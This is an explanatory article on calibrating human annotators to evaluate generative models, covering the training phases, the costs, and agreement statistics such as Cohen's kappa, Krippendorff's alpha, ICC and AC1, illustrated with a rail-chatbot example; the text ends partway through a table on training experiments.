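# Calibrating human annotators to evaluate generative models: training in phases, consistency and cost

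## What human evaluation of generative models is, and what calibrating annotators means

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, video or speech on request. In a human evaluation, people called annotators, or raters, judge a sample of the model's outputs using written guidelines, which include instructions, definitions, scales and examples. Developers use the judgments to compare models, to find faults, and increasingly to decide whether they can trust a cheaper automatic score.

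Calibrating annotators means training them to read the guidelines the same way before the real work begins. Typically everyone judges the same small sample alone, then the team compares results, discusses the differences and rewrites whatever part of the guidelines caused them. The word has a different, better-known meaning in machine learning, where a model is "well calibrated" if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. The word is also applied to automated judges, which are language models that grade model outputs. In *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, calibrating the judge meant refining its prompt and comparing its scores with people's.

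### Why people still do the judging

Unlike arithmetic, generated speech has no answer key for a program to mark it against. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, shows this with the sentence "I like apples". A speaker may stress any of the three words, and the text does not specify which. Averaging the versions does not help, because nobody talks like the average. If a team took one good recording as the standard, a system that stressed a different word would wrongly lose marks. Summaries, stories, advice and pictures have the same problem. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, note that longer generated texts come without reference answers and that automated metrics work poorly on them.

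Automatic scores exist for all these media, but they can miss what people notice. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* that the usual video metrics correlate only weakly with human perception. For *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation* (2026), annotators compared 108 pairs of videos for factuality and helpfulness. Two common measures, of image quality and smoothness of motion, matched the human choices 38.9% and 39.8% of the time, both worse than chance. A measure built to assess facts matched the choices on factuality 70.8% of the time. Only one annotator judged each pair, so these figures also reflect individual annotators' quirks.

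*Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) reports a subtler failure. Fifteen Japanese listeners rated clips from 1 to 5. Light clipping, a distortion that cuts off the loudest peaks, lowered their average rating from 3.49 to 1.73, but the score from DNSMOS, an automatic scorer, fell only from 3.81 to 3.40. Yet of the six scorers tested, DNSMOS came closest to the listeners' ranking of the clips. So a scorer can rank clips decently and still greatly misjudge how bad a distorted clip sounds, and human ratings are needed to detect the error. Developers also train many such scorers on ratings from past listening tests, and King warns that the scorers have trouble with new forms of speech generation.

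### What annotators do

Suppose a passenger asks a rail company's chatbot whether she can get a refund for a cancelled train and how long it takes. The chatbot replies, "So sorry about that! Yes, you can claim a full refund. Refunds usually arrive quickly."

On a rating scale, the annotator gives this answer a number, such as 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. Speech researchers average such numbers into a mean opinion score. According to King, listeners' scores for one system depend strongly on what else they hear in the same test, so scores from different tests can't be compared. *Position* (2025), a paper on text-to-speech evaluation, adds that scores cluster near the top of the scale as systems improve.

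A yes/no criterion is narrower, such as "Does the answer state how long the refund takes?" It leaves less room for taste, though somebody has to pick the right questions. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which tested models' feedback on fiction, scored each yes as 1 and each no as 0 and averaged over annotators.

In a pairwise comparison, the annotator also sees a second answer, perhaps "Yes. Use the refund form on our website; the money reaches you within 14 days", and picks the better one. *WorldJen* (2026), a video benchmark, forbids ties and instructs annotators to ignore flaws that both videos share. *TTSDS2* (2025) uses a graded version for speech, from −3 (the first clip is much worse) to +3 (much better), which can separate systems whose single-clip scores are all at the top of the scale. The drawback is the number of pairs to compare, which is 45 for ten systems.

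Error marking requires the most detail. The annotator highlights "usually arrive quickly" (the error span), labels it "vague" and rates its severity. Omissions are harder to mark because there is nothing to highlight. In *SiniticMTError* (2025), a set of marked-up translations, annotators type the missing words into a corrected version and mark them there.

Mei and colleagues coded 284 papers on longer generated text from recent computational linguistics conferences. Yes/no judgments appeared in 26% of them, pairwise comparisons in 22%, and their two kinds of rating scale in 22% and 21%. Their count has no separate entry for error marking and leaves out translation, where error marking fits naturally.

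### Who the annotators are

Annotators may be crowd workers, who take on short paid tasks through platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, students and laboratory members, who are close at hand, or domain experts, such as physicians or translators. Quite often the researchers do the judging themselves. Among the papers that gave any background on their annotators, Mei and colleagues found domain experts in 50% (by the papers' own description), students in 31% and the papers' authors in 13%. Shi and colleagues note that researchers in video work mostly recruit annotators directly rather than through a crowd platform.

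Who should judge depends on what the judge has to know. Any adult can see that "quickly" is not a length of time, but only someone who knows the company's rules can say whether 14 days is correct. King writes that developers of a speech system can often hear which component caused a fault but are biased listeners, so published tests rely on ordinary listeners who stand in for future users. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) scored 4,134 chatbot answers themselves, then hired two outside raters to score 191 of them and see whether people who had not written the scoring rules could apply them. They concede that their own agreement proved little, because two people who wrote the rules together are almost certain to agree.

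### The phases of a calibrated evaluation

Teams differ in the details but follow the steps in roughly the same order. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) describes this order for collections of text, and *KnowVis* (2026) describes much the same one for generated images.

The rail company's team starts by drafting guidelines for rating helpfulness from 1 ("useless") to 5 ("fully answers the question"), with a sample answer for each score. Boudoua and colleagues would add an "I don't know" option so that annotators don't have to force an unclear item into a category.

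Next, three annotators, Ana, Ben and Carla, train by reading the guidelines and studying answers that come with a score and the reasons for it. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, annotators saw three such examples for every category of risk: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. Annotators probably learn the most from the borderline examples.

Now all three judge the same 30 chatbot answers, called the calibration set, without talking to each other. The refund answer gets a 4 from Ana, a 2 from Ben and a 4 from Carla. If Ben had heard the other scores first, he might have gone along with them, and no one would have noticed the weak spot in the guidelines. Calibration sets are small. Ariel and Laban used 10 answers, while Boudoua and colleagues suggest 40 to 50 articles.

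The team then measures agreement between annotators, usually with a coefficient that corrects for chance, and looks at where their scores differ. Most of the disagreement comes from questions with two parts.

In the discussion Ana says that the chatbot answered the main question. Ben says that the passenger asked two things and got one. Neither was careless; the guidelines simply did not cover the case. The team adds a rule: an answer that leaves part of the question open scores 3 at most. Finding the cause before choosing the cure matters a good deal here. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish five sources of trouble, each with its own remedies:

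| Source | In the refund case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Ben overlooks a written rule | Retrain him, give feedback or drop him |
| Ambiguity | No rule covers two-part questions | Improve the guidelines |
| Impossibility | The passenger's question is missing from the record | Restore the data or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | Ana values an apology, Ben finds it irritating | Improve the guidelines |
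| Identity | The team wants passengers' views but staff do the rating | Change who annotates |

So retraining Ben would have been the wrong response. The remedy for subjectivity is the most debatable of the five, because a rule can hide a difference in values without removing it.

A second round follows, preferably on fresh answers, because annotators would remember what the group decided about the old ones. *SciEval* (2026), a benchmark on science teaching materials, instead had two coders re-score the same 29 lessons after their discussions. If Ana and Ben now apply the new rule but Carla still rewards politeness, the team can train her further or leave her out. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a pilot from the later training of newcomers. In a pilot, disagreement is a reason to change the guidelines. When a newcomer joins later, the team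 compares that person's labels with reference labels, which usually come from experts. A poor match may mean retraining, though the paper's preferred approach is to refine the guidelines even then. *SafeTutors* sets a pass mark of 80% agreement with reference labels.

In the experience of Boudoua and colleagues, two calibration rounds are usually enough. Annotators for *RoboJudge* (2026), a benchmark on robot videos, went through four, and exact agreement rose from 32.8% to 52.9%. The procedure in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) allowed one meeting, fixed in advance, and ruled out further rounds to reach a target. This limit helps because a team that repeats rounds until agreement looks good may stop at one where it was high by chance.

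After that, the team freezes the guidelines and runs the main evaluation, in which annotators again work alone. To limit fatigue, Ariel and Laban prescribe batches of at most 20 answers, a ten-minute break after each batch, and no more than 60 answers a day. Where scores still differ widely, the team adjudicates, which means settling the case by discussion, vote or expert decision.

Monitoring continues while annotators score. The rail team mixes the old refund answer, with its agreed score of 3, in with the new ones. If Ben gives it a 5 in the third week, his standard has drifted. In *ESC-Skills* (2026), on emotional support conversations, 5% of the items appeared twice, and the rules excluded any annotator whose two scores differed by two points or more on over a fifth of the repeats. For *Help Me Write a Story*, the researchers checked every annotator after each batch and had others redo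 the work of those who failed.

### What the work costs

The bill has four main parts, and they grow with different things. A rough formula is

total cost = G + A × T + N × K × J + S

where G is the cost of writing and revising the guidelines, A the number of people the team trains, T the cost of training one of them, N the number of items, K the number of annotators who judge each item, J the cost of one judgment (mostly time), and S supervision, which includes leading discussions, adjudicating and monitoring. A counts people like Carla, whom the team may train and then lose. G and T do not depend on N, so calibration weighs heavily on a small evaluation and lightly on a large one. Listening tests also need controlled conditions and a broad pool of listeners, which *Position* names as major demands on time and money.

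### Agreement, accuracy and validity

Calibration can serve three aims, and success at one does not guarantee the others. Consistency means that annotators agree with each other. Accuracy here means that they agree with reference labels. Validity means that the scores measure what they are supposed to, which for a chatbot is usually something that matters to its users.

Ana, Ben and Carla may all give a 5 to the fuller refund answer, which promises the money within 14 days. If the company in fact takes two months, a refunds clerk would give it a 2, and the three are consistent but inaccurate. If 14 days is right and the clerk also gives it a 5, the score is consistent and accurate. But passengers may still fail to find the form on the website, so the score is weak evidence of whether they get their money back. Training works directly on the first two aims, consistency and accuracy, and each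 can be tracked with a number. Evidence on the third, whether scores reflect real outcomes, has to come from outside the annotation, for instance from what passengers do next.

High agreement alone does not establish all three. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) treats it as a sign of clear guidelines and reproducible results, and low agreement as a possible sign of vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task. But high agreement does not show that the judgments are right. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can all misread a concept in the same way, and a calibration meeting might even spread the misreading. Most of the annotation managers they interviewed still tried to reach high agreement. They knew that it did not prove correctness, but felt that outsiders would not accept their data without it.

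Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compares two panels of annotators that were each consistent but disagreed with each other. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated the same 1,600 machine-written summaries from the same instructions. A single crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), but the two panels' average scores correlated at no more than 0.07. The cause is unknown. The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, since the experts had a second round in which they saw each other's first scores. The comparison doesn't prove the experts right, but the crowd's scores were of little use for ranking the systems, because they varied with the news article behind a summary and hardly at all with the system that wrote it.

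## How agreement between annotators is measured

Suppose the rail company's team replaces the 1-to-5 scale with a yes-or-no judgment of whether each chatbot answer is acceptable. Ana and Ben judge the same 100 answers independently and agree on 90. Their percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same verdict, is 90%.

A high agreement rate means less if the annotators would often have matched by chance. If nearly every answer is acceptable, two people who clicked "acceptable" almost every time without reading would match on most answers. Chance-corrected coefficients compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from the annotators' label frequencies alone.

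### Cohen's kappa, worked through

Jacob Cohen published his kappa coefficient in 1960. It suits two annotators who both sort every item into unordered categories:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

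Ana's and Ben's verdicts look like this:

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Ana rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Each annotator accepted 90% of the answers. If they had judged independently, both would accept an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would reject it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = 0.82. Their observed agreement was 0.90, which gives κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

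Now suppose they judge a second batch, from a worse chatbot. They agree on accepting 45 answers and rejecting 45, and the 10 disagreements again split 5 and 5. Each annotator accepted half the answers, so Pₑ = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and κ = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Percent agreement is still 90%, but kappa has nearly doubled.

### More annotators, ordered scales and missing judgments

When Carla joins, the team can use Fleiss' kappa, which works for any fixed number K of annotators per item. It starts from the share of annotator pairs who agree on item i:

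Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (K(K − 1))

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of annotators who gave item i the label j. If two accept an answer and one rejects it, Pᵢ = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all N items. To get Pₑ, the team squares each label's share of all the judgments and adds up the squares. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Fleiss' kappa suits unordered labels and requires the same number of judgments for every item, though not from the same people.

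In both formulas every mismatch counts the same, so a 4 against a 5 costs as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, for two annotators and an ordered scale, gives partial credit for near misses:

κw = 1 − Σ w·o / Σ w·e

The sums run over every possible pair of scores. For each pair, o is the share of items that received those two scores, e is the share expected by chance, and w is the penalty for disagreement. The penalty is either the distance between the scores (linear weights) or the square of that distance (quadratic weights). *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used weighted kappa for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, so that 0 against 0.5 counted as a smaller disagreement than 0 against 1.

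The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate 100 answers "poor", "fair" or "good". Both rate the same 40 answers "poor". Each rates 30 of the other 60 "fair" and 30 "good", but they agree on only 30 of those 60, as many as expected by chance. Ordinary kappa is 0.55, while linear weights give 0.67 and quadratic weights give 0.78, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the team states which weights it used.

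Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these coefficients. It takes any number of annotators, several kinds of scale and incomplete data, and it works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two judgments of the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between any two judgments in the whole data set, whichever items they belong to. The team chooses a distance function that fits the scale. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference. For ordered categories, the team adds the number of judgments that fall between the two categories to half the number in the two categories themselves, then squares the total.

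A tiny example, with two judgments missing, shows the steps:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Answer 2 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Answer 3 | 1 | – | 2 |

With squared differences, the three pairs of scores for answer 1 have distances of 4, 0 and 4, which average 8/3. Answer 2 has a distance of 0 and answer 3 a distance of 1. Weighting each answer by its number of judgments gives Dₒ = (3 × 8/3 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 7, or about 1.43. The average distance over all 21 pairs of the seven scores, Dₑ, is about 5.14, so α = 1 − 1.43 / 5.14 ≈ 0.72. If every mismatch counts as 1 instead, alpha for the same scores is only 0.33. An answer with a single judgment is excluded because it has no second score to compare.

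For two annotators and unordered labels, alpha nearly equals Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the annotators' label frequencies before working out chance agreement, as AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* shows. *Counting on Consensus* describes alpha in this case as equivalent to Cohen's kappa, which is not quite right. The two differ when one annotator is more lenient. Suppose Ana and Ben both accept the same 30 of 100 answers, both reject another 30 and disagree on the remaining 40. If the disagreements split evenly, kappa and alpha are both about 0.20. If Ana accepted all 40 and Ben rejected them all, kappa rises to 0.31 and alpha stays at 0.20. For the same number of disagreements, kappa is therefore higher when the annotators differ systematically in strictness. This is odd for a measure of agreement and a drawback for calibration, because training tries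 to reduce such differences.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual measure for scores that a team plans to average. It splits the variance of the scores into real differences between items, differences in how strict the annotators are, and everything left over.

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(annotators) + V(rest))

Suppose the variance is 1 between items, 0.5 from differences in annotators' strictness and 1.5 from residual error. ICC(2,1), which describes how reliable a single annotator's score is, is then 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1.5) ≈ 0.33. ICC(3,1) leaves out differences in strictness and gives 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.40. It is appropriate when the same people score everything and only the order of the items matters. ICC(2,k) describes the average of k annotators and divides the last two variances by k, so with five annotators it is 1 / (1 + 2/5) ≈ 0.71. Because the same data can yield 0.33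 or 0.71, readers can't interpret an ICC unless the report specifies the version. An ordinary correlation can't replace ICC(2,1) because it ignores differences in strictness. If Ben always scores one point below Ana, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

Error spans need another approach because annotators choose where each span begins and ends. *Counting on Consensus* describes the common solution, an F1 score, which is twice the number of matching spans divided by the total number both annotators marked. If Ana marks 4 spans, Ben marks 6 and 3 match exactly, F1 = 6/10 = 0.60. F1 does not correct for chance, and with exact matching, a span one word longer than the other annotator's counts as a miss. A more elaborate coefficient, gamma, aligns the spans, then corrects for chance.

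### When one label dominates

The drop in kappa from 0.80 to 0.44 in the worked example illustrates the prevalence problem, in which kappa falls as one label becomes more common, even when percent agreement stays the same. Evaluators of generative models often face this problem because most outputs of a good model are acceptable.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show that kappa depends on how common each verdict is. In their example, two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, yet kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa was 0.77.

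AI research has more extreme cases of high agreement with low kappa. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), three experts checked labels that a language model had attached to records of AI agents at work. They agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067. One pair agreed on 98.8% of 415 labels and had a kappa of −0.006. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly 0 wherever one annotator gave every item the same label. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that kappa is undefined if two graders both pass everything, because observed and expected agreement are both 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

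These low kappa values carry some information. The two experts with 98.8% agreement disagreed on five labels, and their kappa could be negative only if they never flagged the same label as wrong. Both may be excellent, but the data contain no evidence that they can recognize the same error. A kappa near zero reflects that lack of evidence, although it is a poor measure of how often they agree.

In pairwise comparisons, kappa can depend on how the team labels the options. If the 100 items are comparisons between an old chatbot and a new one, and "accepts" in the first table means "prefers the new one", kappa is 0.44. If the software shows the two answers in random order and the team records "left" or "right" instead, the same judgments produce a table of about 45, 45, 5 and 5, and kappa is about 0.80.

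Statisticians have proposed two main remedies. The first is AC1, by Kilem Gwet. The objection to kappa in AgreeStat's chapter is that multiplying label frequencies gives a probability of agreement only if the two annotators' ratings are independent, which they plainly are not when both people have read the answers and mostly agree. Gwet instead imagines that annotators flip a fair coin on some items and know the answer on the rest. Chance agreement is then half the share of items on which at least one of them guesses. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "acceptable" verdicts. The estimate is 1 when the verdicts split evenly and approaches 0 when one dominates. Halving it gives:

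AC1 = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

With C categories, Pₑ is the sum of πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) over all categories, divided by C − 1. A weighted version for ordered scales is called AC2.

The other remedy is prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which sets chance agreement for two categories at one half whatever the annotators did:

PABAK = 2Pₒ − 1

The table compares the coefficients on four batches of 100 answers. Negative agreement, in the last column, is the chance that if one annotator rejected an answer, the other did too. Its formula is 2d / (2d + b + c), where d is the number of answers both annotators rejected and b + c is the number on which they disagreed.

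| Batch | Both accept | Both reject | Disagree | Kappa | AC1 | PABAK | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mostly acceptable | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated verdicts | 81 | 1 | 18 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| No shared rejection | 80 | 0 | 20 | −0.11 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The bottom row is the example that Vach and Gerke (2023) use against AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. Ana and Ben each reject ten answers, but never the same one. This is the lowest agreement possible with those totals, yet AC1 is still 0.76. Vach and Gerke trace the problem to Gwet's expression for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), which is also the probability that two independent annotators who use the labels at the same rates disagree. As a result, AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided,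 even though agreement by luck becomes more likely. They leave open whether AC1 might be useful in its own right, but reject it as a replacement for kappa.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 in all cases. Three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. All three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues consider kappa misleading here. But one evaluator found four community trials, another found none and the third found six, so all three never agreed that any trial was a community trial. If the purpose was to find community trials, the low kappa was a useful warning.

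A simpler weakness of PABAK is that it adds no information to percent agreement. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (Chen, Faris and colleagues, 2009) compared the diagnosis codes on 4,008 hospital records with a thorough reading of the patients' charts. The charts showed obesity in 8.3% of patients and the codes in 1.9%, partly because staff left it out under the coding rules. PABAK was high, at 0.86, even though kappa was 0.28 and agreement on the positive cases was 0.30.

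The rail company is mainly concerned with bad answers, so the most useful number for the mostly acceptable batch is the negative agreement of 0.50, which means that when one annotator rejects an answer, the other also rejects it half the time. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to report kappa, agreement on each category and all four counts, from which readers can calculate anything else. If a team wants a second coefficient, it should choose it before seeing the data, because coefficients can differ enough to make it very tempting to pick the more favourable one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* chose kappa and AC1 in advance, and in one round with 74% raw agreement they came out at 0.31 and 0.60.

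### How little a small calibration set proves

If Ana and Ben match on 16 of 20 calibration answers, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. All the true rates in that range are reasonably compatible with the result. The figures come from Wilson's formula for a proportion p among N items:

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

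When observed agreement is 80%, the 95% confidence interval is 71% to 87% for 100 answers and 74% to 85% for 200. The interval for kappa is wider because kappa subtracts chance agreement and rescales what remains. If the labels split evenly and chance agreement is 50%, the interval for 20 answers, 58% to 92%, corresponds to a kappa between about 0.17 and 0.84.

Improvement is even harder to establish. Suppose agreement rises from 14 out of 20 in the first calibration round to 17 out of 20 on fresh answers in the second. The gain is 15 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −10 to +40. The discussion between the rounds may have helped, but we can't tell from these results. The formulas also assume that items are independent. Kowalska and colleagues warn that treating both eyes of the same dog as separate cases makes the interval too narrow. Several answers from one conversation cause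 the same problem.

The agreement estimate depends on how the team picks the items as well as how many it picks. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that non-random samples can seriously bias the estimate. In Chen and colleagues' hospital data, kappa for heart attacks was 0.71 in the random sample and 0.88 in a subsample in which half the records carried the diagnosis code, although both figures came from the same coding and chart review. A calibration set full of borderline answers, by contrast, will probably make agreement look worse than it will be in the main evaluation.

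Random samples also have a drawback, because they contain few rare items. In Jarmak's example, a system produces 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 with defects. A sample of 100 in those proportions contains two defects, so missing one of them changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak proposes sampling equal numbers of each kind and then reweighting the results to match the real proportions. A team can still train on mostly hard cases, but it would be a mistake to report agreement on those cases as an estimate for the whole set.

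### Thresholds and where they come from

The most common labels for kappa values come from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. They offered no evidence for these cut-offs. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide.

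Klaus Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. Researchers in that field commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. The thresholds are based on the principle that the minimum should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. A score of 0.65 is unusable under these thresholds, but Landis and Koch would call it substantial, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the minimum acceptable kappa at 0.6.

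No fixed cut-off can work for every task, because the coefficients depend on more than the annotators' skill. They also depend on prevalence, as the worked example showed, and on the number of categories. If two annotators are each right 85% of the time, the categories are equally common, and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, their kappa is 0.49 ("moderate") with two categories, 0.60 with three, and 0.69 ("substantial") with ten.

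Applying Landis and Koch's labels to a coefficient other than kappa adds to the problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two experts judged whether each of 908 comments from reviews of scientific papers was correct, and they agreed on 85.8% of them. The paper labels this same agreement "fair" based on a kappa of 0.28 and "almost perfect" based on an AC1 of 0.82. Both Vach and Gerke and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* reject using the labels for AC1.

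An agreement threshold is still useful as a stopping rule, provided the team sets it in advance for its own task, specifies the coefficient, and uses enough items to tell a pass from a fail.

### When to compute agreement

Teams should compute agreement before adjudication. Once annotators have settled their disagreements, their labels match by construction, so 100% agreement shows only that they reached a decision. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, two annotators judged the items independently, and the researchers calculated agreement before the pair resolved their differences to create reference labels.

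The items should also be new to the annotators. When the coders for *SciEval* re-scored their old lessons after two adjudication meetings, kappa rose from 0.23 to 0.72. Some of that rise may have come from remembering those lessons, which would not help the coders agree on the 221 lessons in the main annotation.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two annotators practiced on one episode, the researchers froze the guidelines, and the annotators then independently labeled 120 other episodes. On one of three criteria, they agreed on only 65% of the episodes. They labeled all 120 again on that criterion and reached 74%. The second figure has the same weakness as *SciEval*'s, but the paper reports both, so readers can use the first as the cleaner estimate.

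### What a coefficient cannot show

Agreement rises when annotators share an error. Suppose the ten disputed answers in the first table all promise a refund within 14 days, but the company takes two months. Ana rejected five of them and Ben the other five. Then a calibration meeting convinces both that 14 days is correct, and they accept all ten. Agreement rises from 90% to 100% and kappa from 0.44 to 1, but each annotator now judges all ten answers wrongly instead of five.

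A coarser scale can also raise kappa. Ana and Ben agreed on every poor answer but could not reliably tell fair from good, so their ordinary kappa was 0.55. If the team merges "fair" and "good" into "acceptable", kappa becomes 1. That result is valid if the team only needs to catch poor answers. If it wants to compare two decent chatbots, the higher kappa is no improvement, because the merged scale removes the distinction it needs.

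An agreement coefficient also doesn't show why annotators disagree. Ten mismatches produce the same kappa whether the guidelines failed to mention two-part questions or one annotator values an apology more than another does. Having annotators score some items twice helps a little. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, annotators matched their own earlier scores on repeated questions 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. If annotators often contradict themselves, some of their disagreement with each other must come from slips or wavering. If they are consistent and still disagree, the cause could be the wording of the guidelines or a difference in values. To find out which, the team has to ask them for their reasons, or clarify the wording and see whether the disagreement goes away. When the cause is a difference in values, *Counting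 on Consensus* suggests that keeping the disagreement as information may be better than forcing a single answer.

### Why rankings can be stable when agreement is low

All these coefficients describe agreement about individual items, but many evaluations only need to know which model is better. Say Ana and Ben judge 100 answers from each of two models, X and Y:

| | Both accept | Only Ana accepts | Only Ben accepts | Both reject |
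|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Model Y | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Together | 74 | 46 | 46 | 34 |

Ana and Ben match on 108 of 200 answers, or 54%. Each accepts 60% of the answers overall, so chance agreement is 52% and kappa is 0.04, which is too low by any common threshold. Yet both accept 70% of model X's answers and 50% of model Y's. The standard error of that 20-point gap is about 7 points for one annotator, so if Ana repeated the exercise on fresh answers from the same models, Y would score higher than X less than once in 500 times.

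Each verdict contains a little information about the model and a lot of noise from the particular answer and the annotator's mood. Over 100 answers, the noise mostly cancels and the information adds up. An experiment with annotators of generated video showed a similar effect. The ICC for averages captures part of this effect, but it applies to averages over annotators for one item. To check a ranking directly, a team can split its annotators or its items in two and see whether both halves rank the models the same way.

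If X led by 2 points instead of 20, 100 answers per model would be far too few to tell which model is better. Averaging removes only noise that is unrelated to the model. If both annotators favor answers that apologize and X apologizes constantly, more answers will make X's lead more stable but won't correct for this bias. Good agreement on items also doesn't guarantee a useful ranking, as Narayanan's crowd workers showed.

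## Experiments on training annotators

If Ana, Ben and Carla agree better in their second calibration round than in their first, the discussion between the rounds may have helped, the second batch of answers may have been easier, or the three may have got used to the task. Only a comparison group that judges the same items without the training can separate these explanations. Few teams that evaluate generative models have used one, and the existing experiments have had mixed results. Crowd workers who tried to spot machine-written text gained very little from short trainings, while a small group that compared generated videos agreed much better after training. Psychologists who study how managers rate employees have run controlled experiments on training since at least the early 1980s, and their work helps explain the difference.

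### Short trainings for spotting machine-written text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to read five stories, local news articles or recipes and decide whether a person or a program had written each one. Workers answered on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and explained their choice. The 780 workers in the first study received no training. Those who judged a mix of human texts and texts by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, were right 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, its much larger successor from 2020, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than chance.

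The workers' reasons help explain the failure. In a sample of 150 answers about GPT-3, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar or style, and only 25% concerned content. Form was a poor guide because GPT-3 wrote fluent prose. Workers also interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways, with some taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. One worker attributed a passage to a person because it lacked an Oxford comma, writing, "A computer would know better." Agreement between workers was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.00 and 0.05 depending on the type of text.

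The researchers then recruited 1,170 new workers and tried three kinds of training, each short enough for a small crowd task. One group read instructions that told them to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Another group practiced on three example passages and saw the right answer and a short explanation after each guess. A third group practiced on pairs of passages with the same opening, one written by a human and one by a machine, and picked the one they thought was the machine's.

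| Training | Pay per worker | Accuracy overall | Stories | News | Recipes | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Examples | $1.75 | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
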